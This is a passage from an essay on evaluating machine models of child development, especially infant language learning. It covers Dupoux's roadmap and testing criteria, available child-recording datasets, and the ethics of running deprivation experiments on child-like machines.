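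The class of environments also has limits, since many conceivable upbringings have never happened and so provide no human results to compare with a machine's. A machine's result for one of these upbringings is a prediction. It deserves more trust if the machine has matched people in a wide range of known environments, especially ones its builders did not use while designing it.

### What researchers have asked for

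Researchers have proposed many standards of success. Dupoux counts five earlier sets of criteria for judging models of language learning, each with between two and nine criteria. In formal learning theory, a learner succeeds if it settles on the right grammar after any finite amount of time, so a learner that took a million years would pass.

He replaced these standards with *cognitive indistinguishability*. A person and a machine are indistinguishable on a given set of tests if their results overlap numerically. The tests should be valid (they measure what they are supposed to measure), reliable, and usable with adults, infants and machines. He thinks that Turing's imitation game is not valid, because "thinking" is too vague to measure and simple tricks with text can fool people.

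Giving the same test to an infant and a program takes some ingenuity, because neither can follow ordinary instructions. An experimenter can play acceptable and unacceptable sequences of sounds to a nine-month-old and measure which she attends to longer. For a program, the experimenter can compare the probabilities it assigns to the same sequences. Both results show whether the learner has learned which sounds can follow which in its language.

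"Overlap" is a weaker standard than a tolerance. The best of Pak and colleagues' artificial chicks may overlap with the real ones even though the two groups are very different. However, Dupoux comes close to specifying a class of environments in which a model must succeed. He wants a model that can learn any human language, and suggests building it with one sample of languages and testing it on another.

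Pak and colleagues go further by requiring animals and machines to grow up in the same environments as well as take the same tests. Their tolerance is a "noise band" around the chicks' average score, whose width is the typical difference between a chick and that average. They reason that no machine can be expected to predict a chick's behaviour better than another chick would. If the machines' average falls inside the band, they count the machines as adequate models of how chicks develop.

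A test of averages can still miss a difference in spread. The chicks spent an average of 88 percent of their time beside their own object, and no chick spent more than 97 percent. If half of the machines had spent all their time beside their object and the other half had spent 76 percent, their average would also have been 88 percent. They would have passed the test, even though half of them spent more time there than any chick did. Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem.

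*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes an "embodied Turing test" that compares how machines and animals deal with the physical world. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. The proposal specifies how to evaluate the machine's behavior but not its upbringing, and a machine could pass if an engineer programmed the dam-building directly.

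### How much of Dupoux's roadmap exists?

Dupoux argued that to build a machine that learns language as infants do, researchers should use learning systems that can handle real quantities of data, give them input as close as possible to what infants' senses receive, and compare them with children on common tests. For the input, he wanted large collections of home recordings that researchers could share without exposing the families. Ten years later, some of what he called for exists.

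**Realistic input.** SAYCam and BabyView provide sound and pictures from children's own positions, though they cover a small share of each childhood. Transcribing the speech is still a problem. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports about 35 errors per 100 words in automatic transcripts of 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children in BabyView. A model trained on such transcripts learns from text that differs noticeably from what the families said. Dupoux wanted models to start from the sound itself, which avoids this problem but makes learning much harder.

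When Dupoux wrote, researchers either published their recordings of children or kept them inside their own institution, as Roy did. Dupoux suggested storing the recordings on secure servers, where families could withdraw them and researchers would see only anonymous or combined results. In practice, access depends more on trust in the researchers. They can apply for SAYCam with the approval of their institution's ethics board, according to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), and *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes it as open to all nonprofit institutes. Dupoux also hoped for recordings as dense as Roy's in many languages, but the densest recent ones, from the 1kD project, come from American homes.

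The least complete part is the set of common tests for children and machines. *BabyVLM-V2* and Lin and colleagues offer tests that suit models trained on infants' recordings, but a test can suit these models without having been given to infants. Dupoux named versions for both children and machines for most kinds of language test, but only a children's version for judging whether a remark suits the situation. Askari and colleagues have since tested BabyLM models on the rules of conversation and compared them with children. There still seems to be no common set of tests that ranges from speech sounds to conversation and has results for children at each age.

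Dupoux is now trying to build the learner as well. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes his plan for an "infant simulator" that would receive realistic speech and produce results comparable with children's over the first three years, initially in English and French. The project will test whether children learn faster because they have a vocal tract (which may help them work out how speech sounds are made), a memory for single events, and a learning system that evolution has shaped to generalise from little data. LSCP, the Paris laboratory where he works, says the team will compare the simulator's learning curves with children's. If the team made this comparison for homes with very different amounts of speech, it would be applying much of the criterion.

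Even the complete roadmap would leave out an important part of an upbringing, which is the child's effect on her own input. Dupoux assumes for simplicity that the child receives a fixed series of inputs that nothing she does can change. He regards this as a worst case, in which parents have priorities other than helping their children learn. A machine that learned a language under these conditions would show that language learning does not require a responsive parent. But the machine would not have had a child's upbringing, just as Held and Hein's passive kitten did not have the active kitten's.

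Dupoux gives "a cautious yes" to the question of whether researchers could extend the approach to a child and a caregiver who respond to each other. They would have to model how the child learns and acts, and how the caregiver interprets the child and replies. Besides testing these parts separately, they would have to check that the simulated conversations look as natural as recorded ones.

### Which of the three goals meets the criterion?

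Copying one particular child is not a well-defined goal under this criterion, which compares distributions, because she provides only one life and we cannot find out how else she might have turned out. Requiring the machine's life to stay close to her actual life would be a poor alternative, since even a perfect biological copy of her, raised in a perfect replica of her home, would probably fail that test because of chance.

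The criterion can make reproducing a typical human learner a definite goal. Researchers can raise many machines, compare them with many children, and measure how far apart the two groups are. They must still specify the environments, the measures and the tolerance before the goal is complete. Two laboratories that choose different ones have different goals, and both may succeed. A small and perhaps realistic goal would be to match, to within 10 points, how grammar scores depend on the age at which a child starts learning a first language. Nobody could tell when they had matched everything about every child, because that goal includes no measures or tolerance.

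Matching a child's abilities by any means is also a well-defined goal, but a different one. Machine B in the example would fully meet it. Since any training is allowed, success does not show whether the machine would respond to a child's upbringing as a child does.

A machine could meet the criterion without working like a child on the inside. Dupoux accepts that a model could pass his language tests while having little in common with an infant's brain. Adding environments makes such a mismatch less likely, because a machine that learns differently has more chances to go wrong, but doesn't rule it out. Researchers who care about the mechanism could add measures of brain activity, but this would make the target much harder to reach.

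### Is a childhood necessary?

Engineers might say that machines have become capable without a child's upbringing. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that models trained on large collections of data can pass for human in conversation with ordinary people. Turing had the same goal for his child machine. Programs such as MuZero have also surpassed human ability in games.

On the engineering question, these results show fairly clearly that much of what Turing wanted does not require a childhood. The models depend on text written by people who had childhoods, but this does not matter to a builder who only wants the ability. The models also need far more data than a child does, which matters to engineers where data are scarce or expensive, as they are for robots and for languages with little written text.

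Dupoux and colleagues make the best engineering case for learning from children. They say that today's models learn essentially nothing after release, so people must retrain them when circumstances change. A machine that chose what to learn and kept learning could cope better in a home or on a street. But this argument supports borrowing only the useful parts of how children learn, and no engineer would want machine A's difficulty with learning languages late.

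A scientist who wants to explain children needs a model that reproduces their weaknesses too. In 2013, for example, Céline Ngon and colleagues ran a simple word-finding program on transcripts of speech to children. It made mistakes such as treating a frequent string of sounds that spans two words as one word. An engineer would have removed these errors, but the researchers played such strings to eleven-month-olds. The babies preferred strings that the program would often mistake for words to rarer ones, and did not distinguish these frequent strings from equally frequent real words.

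Machines could also help with the dispute about what is innate. Dupoux proposes to build several models that can all learn a language and find out how much each has to start with. The smallest starting point that works would be an upper limit on what a learner needs. Children might start with more than that, so the models would also have to match how children respond to different upbringings. Language models that pass for adults do not help answer this question, because they learned in a way that no child could.

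### Experiments that nobody may do on a child

The scientific aim leads to an ethical problem. Researchers would value a faithful machine most for experiments they are not allowed to do on children. They could withhold language from a thousand machines until different ages, or give them food and warmth but nobody who responded to them. The results would apply to children only if the machines resembled children in the relevant ways. But if a machine needs company as a child does, and suffers without it, there is the same kind of reason not to do the experiment on the machine.

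The machine's artificial origin would not be a good reason to treat it differently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defend the principle that how a mind came into being does not affect its moral status, which is roughly how much its interests count. We already accept this for children conceived in a laboratory dish, who have the same rights as any others. The principle does not show that any machine has moral status, only that having been built is not a reason to deny it.

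In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that one being can deserve less consideration than another only if there is a relevant difference between them, and that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. They also think we would probably owe more to machines with minds like ours than we owe to human strangers. Researchers who had made such a machine and chosen its upbringing would be more like its parents than like strangers to it.

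In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that we have a moral reason not to set up something today that will harm a being who comes into existence tomorrow. This counts against planning a machine's deprivation before switching it on, even if a researcher replies that the machine would not otherwise have existed. Bostrom also holds that it is generally wrong to create a person whose life we expect not to be worth living. That rule alone would permit some of the experiments, because people with deprived childhoods can have lives worth living.

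All these arguments depend on whether the machine has interests, and a machine can behave like a child without feeling anything. A program that passes a grammar test gives us no reason to think that it suffers. Schwitzgebel and Garza count conscious experience among the psychological properties that matter, so a machine without it would differ from a child in a relevant way, however similar its behaviour. People could still sympathise with a machine that cried convincingly, even if it felt nothing. Dupoux and colleagues warn that people may read too much into human-like machines, become attached to them and trust them when they should not.

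Behaviour is also weak evidence in the other direction, because observers can dismiss signs of real pain. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors doubted that babies feel pain as adults do. They explained the babies' reactions as reflexes. Researchers with a strong interest in deprivation experiments might be tempted to explain away a machine's reactions in the same way.

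The case for protection becomes stronger if the resemblance goes beyond outward behaviour. Dupoux and colleagues expect machines that learn for themselves to rely on signals from their bodies, such as damage or low energy. They write that a machine's moral status is an unresolved question to the extent that it processes these signals in ways that work like pain or fear in animals. Such a signal would interrupt whatever the machine was doing, make it avoid the cause in future, and change what it learned. No test of the machine's abilities can settle whether the signal would also hurt. A builder who copied human drives to get human responses to neglect would install many of the features that make the question serious.

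*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that digital minds may differ from us in important ways, so applying current human norms to them would not always be right. For example, researchers could save a machine's state before an experiment and restore it afterwards. This would undo the kind of lasting damage that neglect does to a child, but the machine would still have gone through whatever it felt in the meantime.

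The criterion partly avoids this problem, because it requires faithfulness only on stated measures. To study how a late first language affects grammar, researchers might be able to use a machine that has sight, memory and a learning rule that changes with age, but nothing like pain or loneliness. They could compare it with deaf adults whose histories we know, and if it matched them, there would be little need to add distress. This does not work for experiments on neglect, where the child's distress may be part of what causes the damage. A machine without distress might develop normally in an institution like those in Bucharest, and researchers would learn only that it lacked something children have.
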